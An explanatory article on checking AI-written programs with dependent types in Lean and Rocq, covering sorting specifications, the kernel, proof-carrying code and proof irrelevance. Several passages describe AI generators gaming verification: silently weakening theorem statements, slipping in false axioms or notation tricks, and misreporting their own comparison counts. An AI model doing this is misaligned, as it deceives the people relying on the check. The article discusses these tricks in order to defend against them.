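# Checking untrusted AI-generated programs with dependent types

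## Programs, specifications and proofs in a dependently typed language

A dependently typed language is a programming language whose types can mention values. Most languages have a type for lists of numbers, but a dependently typed language also has types for lists of exactly five numbers and for lists that are sorted rearrangements of some other list. Types this precise can serve as specifications, or formal statements of what a program must do. The type checker, which compares programs with their types, can then confirm that a program meets its specification on every possible input before anyone runs it. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Agda, Idris and F* are dependently typed.

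*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq, traces machine-checked proof to Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn built in 1967 for writing mathematics that a machine could check. For most of the time since, people wrote the proofs by hand, and the labour this took limited how much they could verify. CompCert, a C compiler proved correct in Rocq, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines.

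AI systems have changed that. In February 2026 the essay's author asked a coding agent to prove one of CertiRocq's transformations correct, using an existing proof about a related transformation as a model. The agent finished the proof, roughly 7,800 lines long, in about four days; a comparable proof had taken the author several months by hand. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, a Microsoft group used language models to verify about fifty textbook algorithms and data structures in F*, and had over 100,000 lines of proof within weeks. People can't carefully review work that fast, so if someone has to read all of it before relying on it, reading replaces writing as the bottleneck. It therefore matters a good deal whether people can rely on such programs and proofs without reading them.

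### From ordinary types to dependent ones

In Lean, a function that sorts lists of natural numbers has the type `List Nat → List Nat`, meaning that it takes a list of natural numbers and returns another. A checker that enforces this type will reject a function that returns text, but it will accept one that returns its input unchanged, reverses it, or always returns the empty list. An ordinary type cannot specify the order of the output or how the output relates to the input, and sorting is defined by both.

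The Lean tutorial, like most others, next introduces a type that includes a length. `Vector α n` is the type of lists whose elements have type `α` and whose length is `n`. Here `α` is a type, but `n` is a number, an ordinary value that a program might compute. The type of a function's result can then depend on the function's argument. For example, a function of type `(n : Nat) → Vector Nat n` takes a number `n` and returns a list of exactly `n` numbers.

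Even a type that specifies only part of a program's behavior can catch mistakes. Weirich (2023), in *Implementing Dependent Types in pi-forall*, describes a function that applies an operation `f` to each element of a list, with a type that requires the output to be as long as the input. If the programmer forgets to apply `f`, the elements have the wrong type, which most functional languages would catch. If the programmer drops an element, the type checker catches the error only because the type includes the list's length.

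Length is still a long way from sortedness, though. For that, types have to be able to express arbitrary statements.

### Propositions as types

In Lean, a proposition such as `1 ≤ 3` is a type, and its elements are its proofs. Proving a proposition `p` means constructing an expression of type `p`, and checking the proof means checking that the expression has that type. Logicians call this the propositions-as-types paradigm, or the Curry-Howard correspondence. Any expression in the language is called a term, so programs and proofs are both terms. A term whose type is a proposition is called a proof term.

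This is less exotic than it sounds. A proof that `p` implies `q` has to turn any proof of `p` into a proof of `q`, so it is a function, and its type is `p → q`. A proof of "`p` and `q`" is a pair with one proof of each. A proof that something holds for every number `n` is a function from numbers to proofs, with a dependent function type, since what it must prove varies with `n`. A false proposition is a type with no elements. The Lean tutorial proves that "`p` and `q`" implies "`q` and `p`" like this:

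```lean
example (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The term takes the pair `h` apart and puts it back together in the other order. A program that swaps the two numbers in a pair does the same thing.

For both programs and proofs, the question is therefore whether a term has a given type. Type theorists express this with the judgement Γ ⊢ a : A, which reads "under the assumptions Γ, the term a has type A". Γ lists the variables in scope with their types. The term a is a program if A is a data type and a proof if A is a proposition.

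### The sorting specification

Frade (2025), in *Insertion Sort*, puts the requirement on a sorting algorithm in one sentence: the output must be a sorted list that is a permutation of the input. The Rocq textbook chapter Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* uses the same two conditions. In Lean they can take this form:

```lean
def Sorted : List Nat → Prop
  | [] => True
  | [_] => True
  | x :: y :: rest => x ≤ y ∧ Sorted (y :: rest)

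def Perm (ys xs : List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ n : Nat, ys.count n = xs.count n
```

The notation `x :: rest` means a list that begins with `x` and continues with `rest`. So an empty list is sorted, and so is a list of one element. A longer list is sorted if its first element is at most its second and everything from the second element onward is sorted. As for `Perm`, the list `ys` is a permutation of `xs` if every number occurs as many times in one as in the other: `[1, 3, 3]` is a permutation of `[3, 1, 3]` but not of `[1, 3]`. (Lean's library has its own relation, `List.Perm`, with the notation `~`, as LeanSearch's *Init.Data.List.Perm* page records. It comes from rules for rearranging lists rather than from counting, but for lists of numbers it amounts to the same thing.)

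The permutation condition is easy to forget. *The Specification Spectrum*, a 2026 essay on AI-written code, gives the example of a test that runs a sorting function on many random lists and compares each element of the result with the next. This is a better test than a few hand-picked examples, but a function that always returns the empty list would still pass it.

With both conditions in hand, the specification fits into the result type of the function:

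```lean
def sortWithProof (xs : List Nat) :
    { ys : List Nat // Sorted ys ∧ Perm ys xs } := ...
```

The part in braces is a subset type. In general, `{ x : α // p x }` is the type of values `x` of type `α`, each paired with a proof that `x` has the property `p`. The Lean reference manual gives the example `{ n : Nat // n % 2 = 0 }`, the even numbers. For the input `[3, 1]`, an element of the sorting type is the list `[1, 3]` paired with a proof term for `Sorted [1, 3] ∧ Perm [1, 3] [3, 1]`. No such proof exists for the list `[3, 1]`, because it would require a proof of `3 ≤ 1`, or for the empty list, because it is not a permutation of the input. Code that needs only the list can use the pair as if it were a plain `List Nat`, and Lean drops the proof.

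The other way to write it keeps the function plain and states its correctness separately:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := ...

theorem sort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    Sorted (sort xs) ∧ Perm (sort xs) xs := ...
```

Lean's library defines `mergeSort` as an ordinary function on lists and proves its properties in separate theorems. The Lean documentation lists `mergeSort_perm`, which proves that the result is a permutation of the input, and `pairwise_mergeSort`, which proves that the result is in order. Because the caller can supply the comparison, the second theorem requires it to be transitive and to relate any two elements in at least one direction.

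The two styles differ little logically. The pair `⟨sort xs, sort_correct xs⟩` turns the plain function and its theorem into an element of the subset type, and taking the components of `sortWithProof xs` recovers a plain result and its proof. In practice, putting the proof inside the result means that the function can't be completed without it, and every caller sees the guarantee in the type. With a separate theorem, the function is easier to read and other people can prove further facts about it later. But the type of `sort` alone doesn't guarantee that it sorts correctly, so someone has to check that the theorem exists and is about the function the program calls.

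### Why propositions have a universe of their own

Lean sorts its types into universes, which are types whose elements are types. Propositions belong to the universe `Prop`, and ordinary data types such as `Nat` and `List Nat` belong to `Type`. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as interchangeable, and its compiler removes proofs from the program that runs. According to the Lean reference manual, a program cannot take a proof apart to produce data, with narrow exceptions. Otherwise, the program's output might depend on a proof that the compiler has removed.

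Two similar-looking types show the difference between a proposition and a type of data. `∃ ys, Sorted ys ∧ Perm ys xs` is the proposition that a sorted rearrangement of `xs` exists. It is true for every `xs`, but a running program cannot get the list from a proof of it. `{ ys : List Nat // Sorted ys ∧ Perm ys xs }` is a type of data whose elements each contain such a list. Someone who wants a sorting program has to ask for the subset type, or for a function with a theorem about it, because a proof of the existence claim can be valid without sorting anything.

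### Two kinds of equality

Since types can contain computations, a checker often has to decide whether two types that look different are the same. For example, it finds that `Vector Nat (2 + 2)` and `Vector Nat 4` match by computing `2 + 2` and getting `4`. Terms that a checker can show to be the same by computing and comparing them are called definitionally equal. According to the Lean reference manual, a term that has one of two definitionally equal types also has the other. A proof of `1 ≤ 3 ∧ True` therefore counts as a proof of `Sorted [1, 3]`, because `Sorted [1, 3]` unfolds to `1 ≤ 3 ∧ True`.

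Computation cannot settle some equalities, even very simple ones. The Imperial College London course notes *Equality* illustrate this with the addition of zero. Lean defines addition on natural numbers by recursion on the second argument, with the clauses `x + 0 = x` and `x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1`. For an unknown number `n`, `n + 0` reduces to `n` by the first clause, but `0 + n` gets stuck because the checker cannot pick a clause without knowing whether `n` is zero.

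```lean
example : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
example (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
example (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := Nat.zero_add n
```

The term `rfl` proves an equality whose two sides are definitionally equal, and Lean rejects it for the last line. That line needs a proof by induction. For zero, `0 + 0` computes to `0`. For `k + 1`, the second clause turns `0 + (k + 1)` into `(0 + k) + 1`, which equals `k + 1` by the induction hypothesis `0 + k = k`. The library includes this proof as `Nat.zero_add`. An equality stated as a proposition and proved by a term is called a propositional equality. Every definitional equality gives a propositional one by `rfl`, but not the other way round.

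*Functional Programming in Lean* defines a function that joins two lists and records the length of the result as the sum of their lengths. Joining an empty list to one of length `k` gives a list of length `k`, but the declared type requires length `0 + k`. Lean reports a type mismatch until the program supplies a proof that the two lengths are equal and uses it to rewrite the type. This happens because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second argument, so it can reduce `k + 0` to `k` automatically but not `0 + k`. If addition were recursive on the first argument, the reverse would be true. Rewriting a function can therefore stop programs whose types mention it from type-checking, even if the new version always returns the same results.

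The textbook describes the arrangement as a division of labour between people and machines. The checker handles the tedious equalities automatically. For the rest, it cannot in general determine whether two expressions are equal, but it can verify a proof found by a person or an AI system.

### Elaborator and kernel

People rarely write proof terms in full. They leave out arguments that a reader could infer, use convenient notation, and often give instructions for finding a proof instead of the proof itself. Lean processes this source text in two stages. First, the elaborator turns it into complete terms of a much simpler core language. It expands notation, fills in missing arguments and runs tactics, which are small programs that build proof terms. It also translates recursive functions into a restricted form of recursion that always terminates. The elaborator is large, and users can extend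 it with their own syntax and tactics.

The kernel then checks that the finished term has the stated type under the rules of the theory. The Lean reference manual describes the kernel as a small type checker for the core language that does not infer omitted arguments or search for proofs. Lean normally records a definition or theorem only after the kernel has accepted it. A buggy tactic may build a wrong proof term, but the manual's introduction points out that this does not threaten soundness, because the kernel still checks the term. The Rocq Prover's *Core language* chapter describes the same division, in which tactics build a proof term step by step and the kernel verifies it.

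When Nowak (2025) asked on the Lean community's chat server whether the elaborator was trusted code, Henrik Böving answered that in the usual sense it was not, since the kernel checks its output, but that it could well mistranslate a statement. The kernel would then check a correct proof of something slightly different from what the person meant. The elaborator has to choose a type even for a bare numeral. Lean reads `2` as a natural number unless the context calls for an integer or some other type.

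### Who does what

A person writes the specification, which for sorting consists of the definitions of `Sorted` and `Perm` and the type or theorem statement that uses them. The AI system, or generator, writes the function and its proof, and the checker accepts or rejects the result. If the checker rejects it, the error message goes back to the generator, which can try again without anyone's help. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that the agent was sometimes left in this loop for hours and produced finished lemmas. The essay states that "The LLM is not trusted"; the user has to trust only the specification and the proof checker.

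For the sorting function, the person reads about ten lines of specification, whether the generator's part runs to fifty lines or five thousand.

All of this assumes that the generator does not change the specification. Language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem statement to make the proof easier, and the same essay lists this among their current failings. A generator that could not prove `Perm ys xs` might delete it from the result type and return the empty list every time. The checker would correctly accept that program, since the empty list is sorted. The person therefore has to compare the statement the checker accepted with the one they wrote, including the definitions it uses.

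## Why a checked program needs no trust in its author

When a type checker accepts a submission, it has established a judgement Γ ⊢ t : T. The term t is what the generator submitted, and T is the specification. Besides the variables in scope, Γ here includes the definitions, theorems and axioms that Lean has already recorded. A fixed list of rules determines which judgements hold. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, give the rule for applying a function, which looks like this in Lean's notation:

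> If Γ ⊢ f : (x : A) → B and Γ ⊢ a : A, then Γ ⊢ f a : B[x := a].

`B[x := a]` is the type `B` with `a` in place of `x`. For example, if `f` has type `(n : Nat) → Vector Nat n`, then `f 5` has type `Vector Nat 5`. Other rules include those for variables, function definitions and definitional equality.

The typing rules depend only on the term t, the type T and the context Γ. A generator may also supply comments, an explanation of its method, or a chain of thought, but none of this affects whether a judgement holds. The kernel checks only the proof term that a tactic script produces, not the script itself.

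The case for relying on an accepted program has two premises. The first is that the checker follows the rules. Researchers have proved this for some checkers, but bugs have made it false for others. The second is that the rules are sound, meaning that they never allow a proof of a false proposition. If both hold, the program meets its specification, even if its author was careless or hostile.

### Two submissions for the sorting task

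Suppose the generator submits an insertion sort:

```lean
def insertNat (n : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => [n]
  | x :: rest =>
    if n ≤ x then n :: x :: rest
    else x :: insertNat n rest

def sort : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => []
  | x :: rest => insertNat x (sort rest)
```

The function `insertNat` puts a number into a sorted list, in front of the first element that is at least as large. To sort a list, `sort` sorts everything after the first element and then inserts the first element. The generator also proves two lemmas about `insertNat`: inserting into a sorted list gives a sorted list, and the result is a permutation of the old list with the new number added. From the first lemma it builds this proof:

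```lean
theorem sort_sorted : (xs : List Nat) → Sorted (sort xs)
  | [] => True.intro
  | x :: rest =>
    insertNat_sorted x (sort rest) (sort_sorted rest)
```

A similar theorem, `sort_perm`, handles permutation. The last definition puts everything together:

```lean
def sortWithProof (xs : List Nat) :
    { ys : List Nat // Sorted ys ∧ Perm ys xs } :=
  ⟨sort xs, And.intro (sort_sorted xs) (sort_perm xs)⟩
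```

`sort_sorted` is a proof by induction, written as a recursive function, and the kernel checks each case. For the empty list, the required type `Sorted (sort [])` computes to `True`, which `True.intro` proves. For a nonempty list, `Sorted (sort (x :: rest))` computes to `Sorted (insertNat x (sort rest))`. The lemma `insertNat_sorted` proves this, given a proof that `sort rest` is sorted, which the recursive call `sort_sorted rest` provides.

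To check the final definition, the kernel adds `xs : List Nat` to the context. By the application rule, `sort xs` has type `List Nat`, so the first component of the pair has the required type. With `sort xs` in place of `ys`, the second component must have type `Sorted (sort xs) ∧ Perm (sort xs) xs`. `And.intro` needs a proof of each half. The two theorems, applied to `xs`, have the right types, so the kernel accepts the definition.

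Now suppose the generator submits a function that always returns the empty list, perhaps with a comment calling it a highly optimized sort:

```lean
def sortWithProof (xs : List Nat) :
    { ys : List Nat // Sorted ys ∧ Perm ys xs } :=
  ⟨[], And.intro True.intro (h xs)⟩
```

The first half of the proof is correct, because the empty list is sorted. For the second half, the generator needs a term `h` of type `(xs : List Nat) → Perm [] xs`. Applied to `[2, 1]`, such a term would prove `Perm [] [2, 1]`, which unfolds to this:

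```lean
∀ n : Nat, [].count n = [2, 1].count n
```

The generator could apply this proof to `2` and get a proof of `[].count 2 = [2, 1].count 2`. The number 2 occurs zero times in the empty list and once in `[2, 1]`, so the two sides compute to `0` and `1`. Lean can prove that `0 = 1` implies `False`, so a suitable `h` would yield a proof of `False`. If the theory is consistent, no such proof exists, and the generator cannot find a suitable `h` by any search method.

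### Who controls the context

The generator could still get its function accepted by assuming what it can't prove:

```lean
axiom h : (xs : List Nat) → Perm [] xs
```

With this line in the file, the kernel correctly accepts the empty-list function, because the judgement holds in a context that contains `h`. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, also uses an axiom, though Lean prints a warning. The receiver therefore has to decide both the specification and which axioms to allow.

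The text of the specification can mislead too, because Lean lets users define their own notation. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, imagines a contractor who delivers a "verified" operating system after tampering with how the proof assistant parses and displays formulas. He thinks that building a proof assistant to withstand such attacks smacks of paranoia, but an untrusted generator's submission might contain this kind of trick.

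SafeVerify, a tool for checking Lean submissions, deals with both problems. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, it takes two compiled files, one from the receiver and one from the generator. The receiver's file contains the required definitions and theorem statements, with `sorry` marking what the generator must fill in. SafeVerify checks that the generator's file implements those statements, replays its contents to guard against manipulation of Lean's environment, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. Someone still has to compile the generator's source first, which is safest in a sandbox because Lean source can run arbitrary code during elaboration.

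### De Bruijn's small checker

The idea of trusting a checker instead of an author goes back to Automath. De Bruijn writes in *A Survey of the Project Automath* (1980) that he conceived the project in 1966. The computer would check a text by formal operations alone, without interpreting its meaning. De Bruijn's *The design of Automath* sums up the principle as "whatever is said correctly, is correct."

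In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, de Bruijn distinguishes between finding proofs and checking them. He compares an automatic theorem prover to a professor, who does the harder work but can choose the topics, and a checker to a student, who has to follow whatever the professor presents. He expects checking to be useful for proofs about software and for arguments too long for one person to follow, especially if a group "possibly of both people and machines" produced them. He doubts that a checker could establish its own reliability. If someone tells us a story and then assures us just as convincingly that it is true, he says, we should prefer confirmation from somebody else.

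Barendregt and Wiedijk turned this into what they call the de Bruijn criterion. In the definition that Paulson quotes, a proof assistant meets the criterion if a small, independent program can check its proofs. The assistant must therefore store each proof in full. Someone who distrusts a proof can then write their own checker and run the proof through it, trusting only that checker and the logic.

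Stored proofs take up a lot of memory, which was scarce in the 1970s. Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF system avoided the problem by keeping only the theorems. Its programming language guaranteed that theorems could be created only by applying the rules of inference. This design is sound, but it leaves no proof for a second program to check, so a sceptic has to trust the system that ran the proof. If the proof term is stored, the receiver of an AI-written program can check it again with a checker that other people wrote.

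### Proof-carrying code

In 1997 George Necula applied the same idea to programs from untrusted sources. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, considers a computer that receives machine code from a stranger and has to decide whether to run it. His protocol has four steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. The policy states which operations the code may perform and under what conditions, what will be true when the code starts, and what the code must make true before it returns.
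2. The producer derives a logical statement from the code and the policy, called a verification condition. If the statement is true, the code obeys the policy. The producer proves it and sends the code and the proof together.
3. The receiver derives the verification condition again from the code that actually arrived, and checks that the proof proves it.
4. If the proof passes, the receiver can run the code as often as it likes without further safety checks.

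The third step prevents a producer from sending a valid proof about some other program. Necula represents the proofs as terms of LF, a small dependently typed calculus, so the receiver checks them with a type checker. He estimates that a simple checker takes a couple of pages of code.

The usual alternative to a proof is a cryptographic signature, which shows who produced the code. Necula points out that trusted people also make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. A proof is about the code itself, so if someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is safe too. In one case study, he wrote network packet filters for use inside an operating system's kernel. They ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in the standard interpreted language, partly because they did not need to check each memory access at run time.

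Necula's policies covered basic safety, such as reading only from valid memory, and his prover found the proofs automatically. He doubted this method would scale to realistic programs, and hoped compilers would one day produce safety proofs as they translated code. Proofs of full correctness took far more work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, a verified operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. Its proof had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines by 2009, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

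In Necula's protocol the producer has to write the proof, so the protocol is more attractive now that AI systems can help with that work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* cites a case in which Ilya Sergey used AI coding assistants to write a 39,000-line Lean proof about the programming language Move in less than a month. The receiver still only has to run a checker.

### Asking AI systems for proofs

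In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose deploying powerful AI only as proof-carrying code. Humans would write the specifications with AI help, and AI systems would write the programs and proofs, "but not the proof-checker." Special hardware would run only code that has a valid proof. They argue that even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof is easy. The checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is only 300 lines of Python.

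If the checker is sound, Tegmark and Omohundro are right that greater intelligence doesn't help anyone prove something false. But they want to apply this argument to drones, DNA synthesis machines and nuclear weapons as well as software. A proof about a drone only covers a mathematical model of it, and the real drone may behave differently. They list bounding the errors in such models among the problems researchers still need to solve.

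*Towards Safe and Hallucination-Free Coding AIs*, by the pseudonymous independent researcher GasStationManager, makes a narrower proposal about the code that people ask AI systems to write. It argues that the easiest attack for a malicious superhuman AI would be to disguise harmful code as ordinary code and persuade people to run it. As a defence, it proposes requiring a machine-checkable proof of correctness in a language such as Lean. In GasStationManager's later demonstration, *Provably-Correct Vibe Coding*, the user writes a specification, a language model writes the program and proof, and SafeVerify checks the result.

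GasStationManager (2024) announced the idea on the Lean community's chat server in *A proposal for Safe and Hallucinatio-free coding AI*. Shreyas Srinivas objected that useful programs almost always have effects, such as reading files or sending data, while the proofs would be about pure functions, which only compute a result from their inputs. GasStationManager called this a fair point and replied that if machines verify the pure parts, the rest may be short enough for a person to read. This partial answer works for a program that reads a file, does a long calculation and prints the result, but less well for one that mostly moves files around.

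*Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) describes a scheme called proof-carrying code completions, in which generated code can affect the outside world only through a fixed list of functions, such as those that open or write files. The user picks a safety property from a menu, and the system turns it into conditions that must provably hold before each call to one of these functions.

Kamran and colleagues tried this on one task: adding a file name to the path of a fixed folder. GPT-4's ordinary Python code accepted names such as `../../etc/passwd`, which lead out of the folder. When GPT-4 wrote the function in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, the function passed verification on the first attempt. But GPT-4 achieved this by adding input conditions to the function, so any code that calls it has to rule out bad file names first. If those input conditions had contradicted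 each other, the verifier would have accepted any code, since no call could satisfy them. They checked for this separately. They also wrote the safety conditions by hand, so the experiment shows that the scheme can work but not how often it would.

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, extend proof-carrying code from programs to individual answers. A public authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate, and an answer y to an input x complies if φ(x, y) = 1. For example, x might be a person's signed tax documents and y the tax due. The AI system returns y with a proof that it complies. Before acting on the answer, the user checks the proof and records a cryptographic commitment to it in a permanent ledger, so that an auditor can later confirm what the user relied on. Each proof covers only one answer, unlike a proof about a sorting function,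 which covers every possible list. Avni and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the rule is right and whether the input is genuine.

### What acceptance guarantees

If Lean accepts the sorting function, then for every list of natural numbers, the function returns a sorted permutation of that list. Whether this is what the user wanted depends on the specification.

Acceptance also means that the function always terminates, since Lean requires this of functions that people want to prove things about. GasStationManager posted an example function that returns an integer greater than its argument `x` and calls itself on `0` if `x` is negative. To show that these calls end, the code names a quantity that shrinks with every call, here the distance of a negative `x` from zero. Other systems guarantee less. Necula's theorem establishes only that the code will meet its final condition if it terminates,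 so a program that loops forever would also pass.

A function that is guaranteed to terminate may still take a very long time. A function could sort a list by trying every rearrangement until it found one in order. It would meet the specification, but a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, and trying a billion per second could take up to 77 years. If the function first built a list of all the rearrangements, it would run out of memory.

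Timing can also leak information. Suppose a function compares a password guess with the real password one character at a time and stops at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, but an attacker who measures how long it takes can work out how many characters were correct. A specification that covers only inputs and outputs does not rule this out.

Effects on the outside world are less of a problem for a function of type `List Nat → List Nat`, because Lean gives programs that read files or use the network a different type. But the guarantee applies only to the term that the kernel checked. Lean's `implemented_by` annotation tells the compiler to run different code in its place, so a receiver should not let a generator use it freely. The compiler, or whatever replaces it, must also be correct. SampCert, a privacy library used in Amazon's AWS Clean Rooms, relies on a custom code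 extractor instead of Lean's compiler (Lean, 2026), so the extractor is part of its trusted base.

A specification can include some of these missing properties. To limit the number of comparisons a sorting function makes, for instance, the specification would have to provide a comparison operation that counts each use, give the function no other way to compare elements, and require a proof that the count stays below some bound. If the function reported its own count, a generator could write it to return a low number regardless of how many comparisons it made.

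### What rejection means

A rejected submission may contain a correct program. If the generator submits the insertion sort above with `rfl` as the proof of `Perm (sort xs) xs`, the kernel will reject the proof because it can't compute how often a number occurs in `sort xs` without a specific value for `xs`. The same function passes with a valid proof. De Bruijn wrote that a checker should reject "all incorrect or incomplete material", and a rejection alone does not show whether the material is incorrect or incomplete.

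A failed check shows only that one particular proof doesn't work. This is consistent with Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They base the claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof, and on the fact that computers have finitely many states. For a completely described finite machine, the claim is true in principle, since a proof could go through the states one by one. But such a proof might be far too long to write down, or nobody may have found it yet.

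To show that a program is wrong, someone has to find an input on which it fails, such as `[2, 1]` for the empty-list function. In January 2025 GasStationManager tried this with a Lean program in which the model DeepSeek v3 had made a logical error. A script generated random inputs and, for each one, tried to prove either that the output met the specification or that it didn't. It found counterexamples, and DeepSeek used them to correct the program.

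Another option is to run the program with extra checks. In *Dynamic Typing with Dependent Types*, Ou, Tan and colleagues (2004) designed a language that lets programmers mark parts of a program as loosely typed. If the type checker can't prove that such a part always stays within the bounds of a list, the compiler adds a test to each lookup. The program may then stop with an error, but it will never read past the end of the list.

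## Proof irrelevance: why it does not matter which proof was supplied

A correct program usually has many proofs of correctness. A generator might prove `sort_perm` with a short induction or with ten thousand lines of unreadable case analysis. In Lean, the choice doesn't affect what the program computes, because Lean's theory treats all proofs of a proposition as equal. This is called proof irrelevance. Abel, Coquand and Pagano (2011), in *A Modular Type-Checking Algorithm for Type Theory with Singleton Types*, credit the idea to de Bruijn, who wanted to reduce the work of formalizing mathematics.

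### The rule

Broekhoff (2025), in *Don’t trust, verify*, a presentation of Mario Carneiro's work on Lean's type theory, gives the rule formally. With ≡ for definitional equality, it looks like this:

> If Γ ⊢ P : Prop, Γ ⊢ p : P and Γ ⊢ q : P, then Γ ⊢ p ≡ q : P.

So `P` has to be a proposition, and `p` and `q` both have to be proofs of it. Their length and method don't matter. Lean therefore accepts `rfl` here:

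```lean
example (P : Prop) (p q : P) : p = q := rfl
```

Lean rejected `rfl` for `0 + n = n` because it could not compute with an unknown number. Here `p` and `q` are also unknown, but the checker does not need to compute with them. It can stop once it has established that both terms prove the same proposition. In *Definitional Proof-Irrelevance without K*, Gilbert, Cockx and colleagues (2019) added a rule of this kind to Rocq and put a test for irrelevance before the step that evaluates the two terms. The rule also does not change how programs run. *Definitional Inversion, Without Normalisation* (2026) describes it as "only an extensionality rule", which adds equalities between terms but no new steps of computation.

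Proof irrelevance can't turn a faulty proof into a valid one, because it applies only to terms that already have type `P`. It also doesn't distinguish proofs that rely on axioms from those that don't. If a file declares `axiom h : P`, then `h` is definitionally equal to every genuine proof of `P`. A receiver who wants to exclude such axioms has to look for them in the proof term.

### Subset types

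Under proof irrelevance, "only the value matters, not the justification" (*Foundations*, 2020). Broekhoff applies the rule to a subset type, the natural numbers below 10. If `h₁` and `h₂` are two proofs of `5 < 10`, then `⟨5, h₁⟩` and `⟨5, h₂⟩` are definitionally equal, because their first components are identical and their second components are equal by proof irrelevance.

The same holds for sorted lists:

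```lean
example (xs ys : List Nat)
    (p q : Sorted ys ∧ Perm ys xs) :
    (⟨ys, p⟩ : { zs : List Nat // Sorted zs ∧ Perm zs xs })
      = ⟨ys, q⟩ := rfl
```

Suppose the generator submits `sortWithProof` and later replaces its proof with a different one, but leaves `sort` alone. The old and new versions are definitionally equal, so every theorem about the old version also holds for the new one.

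If the generator replaces the insertion sort with a merge sort, the new function returns the same list for every input, because a list of numbers has only one sorted permutation. But this equality is only propositional, so someone has to prove it.

### Why a program may not open a proof

If programs could read data out of proofs, irrelevance would make the theory inconsistent. Consider the proposition that 12 has a proper divisor, meaning here a divisor other than 1 and 12:

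```lean
def HasDivisor : Prop :=
  ∃ d : Nat, 1 < d ∧ d < 12 ∧ 12 % d = 0

theorem p : HasDivisor := ⟨3, by decide⟩
theorem q : HasDivisor := ⟨4, by decide⟩
```

The expression `12 % d` is the remainder when 12 is divided by `d`, and the tactic `by decide` proves simple facts about particular numbers by calculation. A witness is a number that makes the existence claim true. The proof `p` uses 3 as its witness, and `q` uses 4.

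Suppose a function `witness : HasDivisor → Nat` could open a proof and return the number inside. A contradiction would follow in four steps:

1. `witness p` computes to `3`, and `witness q` computes to `4`.
2. By irrelevance, `p ≡ q`.
3. A function gives definitionally equal results for definitionally equal arguments, so `witness p ≡ witness q`.
4. Therefore `3 ≡ 4`, and `rfl` proves `3 = 4`.

Since `3 = 4` implies `False`, and `False` implies anything, a generator could then prove that the empty list is a permutation of every input.

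Lean prevents this by rejecting the definition of `witness`:

```lean
def witness (h : HasDivisor) : Nat :=
  match h with
  | ⟨d, _⟩ => d
```

A program may open an existence proof only when building another proof. For instance, a proof that 12 is not prime may open `p` and use the 3. This is harmless because proof irrelevance makes the resulting proof equal to any other proof that 12 is not prime.

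Rocq applies the same restriction to its ordinary `Prop`. *The Rooster and the Syntactic Bracket* (2013) gives two example programs that Rocq's type checker rejects. One returns the witness from an existence proof, like the function above. The other takes a proof of "A or B" and returns `true` if the proof is of A and `false` if it is of B. When A and B both hold, "A or B" has a proof of each kind, so the four steps above would lead to `true = false`.

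Even with the restriction, Lean's axiom of choice can produce a number from a proof of `HasDivisor`. The number is an unspecified divisor of 12, and it is the same for `p` and `q`. Lean can't evaluate it to 3 or 4, so the argument fails at its first step. For the same reason, Lean won't compile a function that has to compute this number when it runs.

A program that needs the actual divisor can instead use the subset type `{ d : Nat // 1 < d ∧ d < 12 ∧ 12 % d = 0 }`, where `⟨3, _⟩` and `⟨4, _⟩` are different elements.

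### Propositions that programs may open

Some useful programs must open a proof to produce data. For example, the function that joins two lists has to open a proof that `0 + k` equals `k` to give its result the declared type. The result's elements come from the list the function already had, and the proof only justifies the change of type.

Lean and Rocq use a test to decide which proofs a program may open. *Definitional Proof Irrelevance Made Accessible* (Felicissimo, Leray and colleagues, 2026) calls it the subsingleton criterion. A proposition passes if it has at most one constructor (a basic way of proving it) and if everything that constructor takes, apart from the proposition's own parameters, is itself a proof. "A or B" fails because it has two constructors. An existence claim has only one, but it also fails because that constructor takes the witness, which is data.

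Felicissimo and colleagues single out three propositions that pass:

- `False` has no constructors. A program that holds a proof of `False` is in a case that can't occur, so it does not need to compute a result there.
- Equality has one constructor, reflexivity, which proves that a term equals itself. Programs open equality proofs to convert values from one type to another, as in the list example.
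- Accessibility is a statement about an element `x` and a relation such as "less than". It holds if every element below `x` is also accessible. Its one constructor takes a proof of this.

Accessibility lets programmers define recursive functions whose termination is not obvious from their form. For example, a function for the greatest common divisor calls itself on smaller and smaller numbers. Unpacking a proof that the current number is accessible gives a proof for each smaller number, which permits the next call. The function gets the numbers from its arguments, not from the proof.

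Gilbert and colleagues show that the criterion is only an approximation. They define `≤` with two constructors. One proves `0 ≤ n` for every `n`, and the other turns a proof of `m ≤ n` into a proof of `m + 1 ≤ n + 1`. This definition fails the criterion because it has two constructors, but `m ≤ n` never has more than one proof, since the numbers determine which constructor applies at each step.

They propose a criterion with three conditions:

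- Every argument of a constructor must be a proof or be recoverable from the statement it proves.
- No two constructors may prove the same statement.
- Any recursion in the definition must visibly go down to smaller cases.

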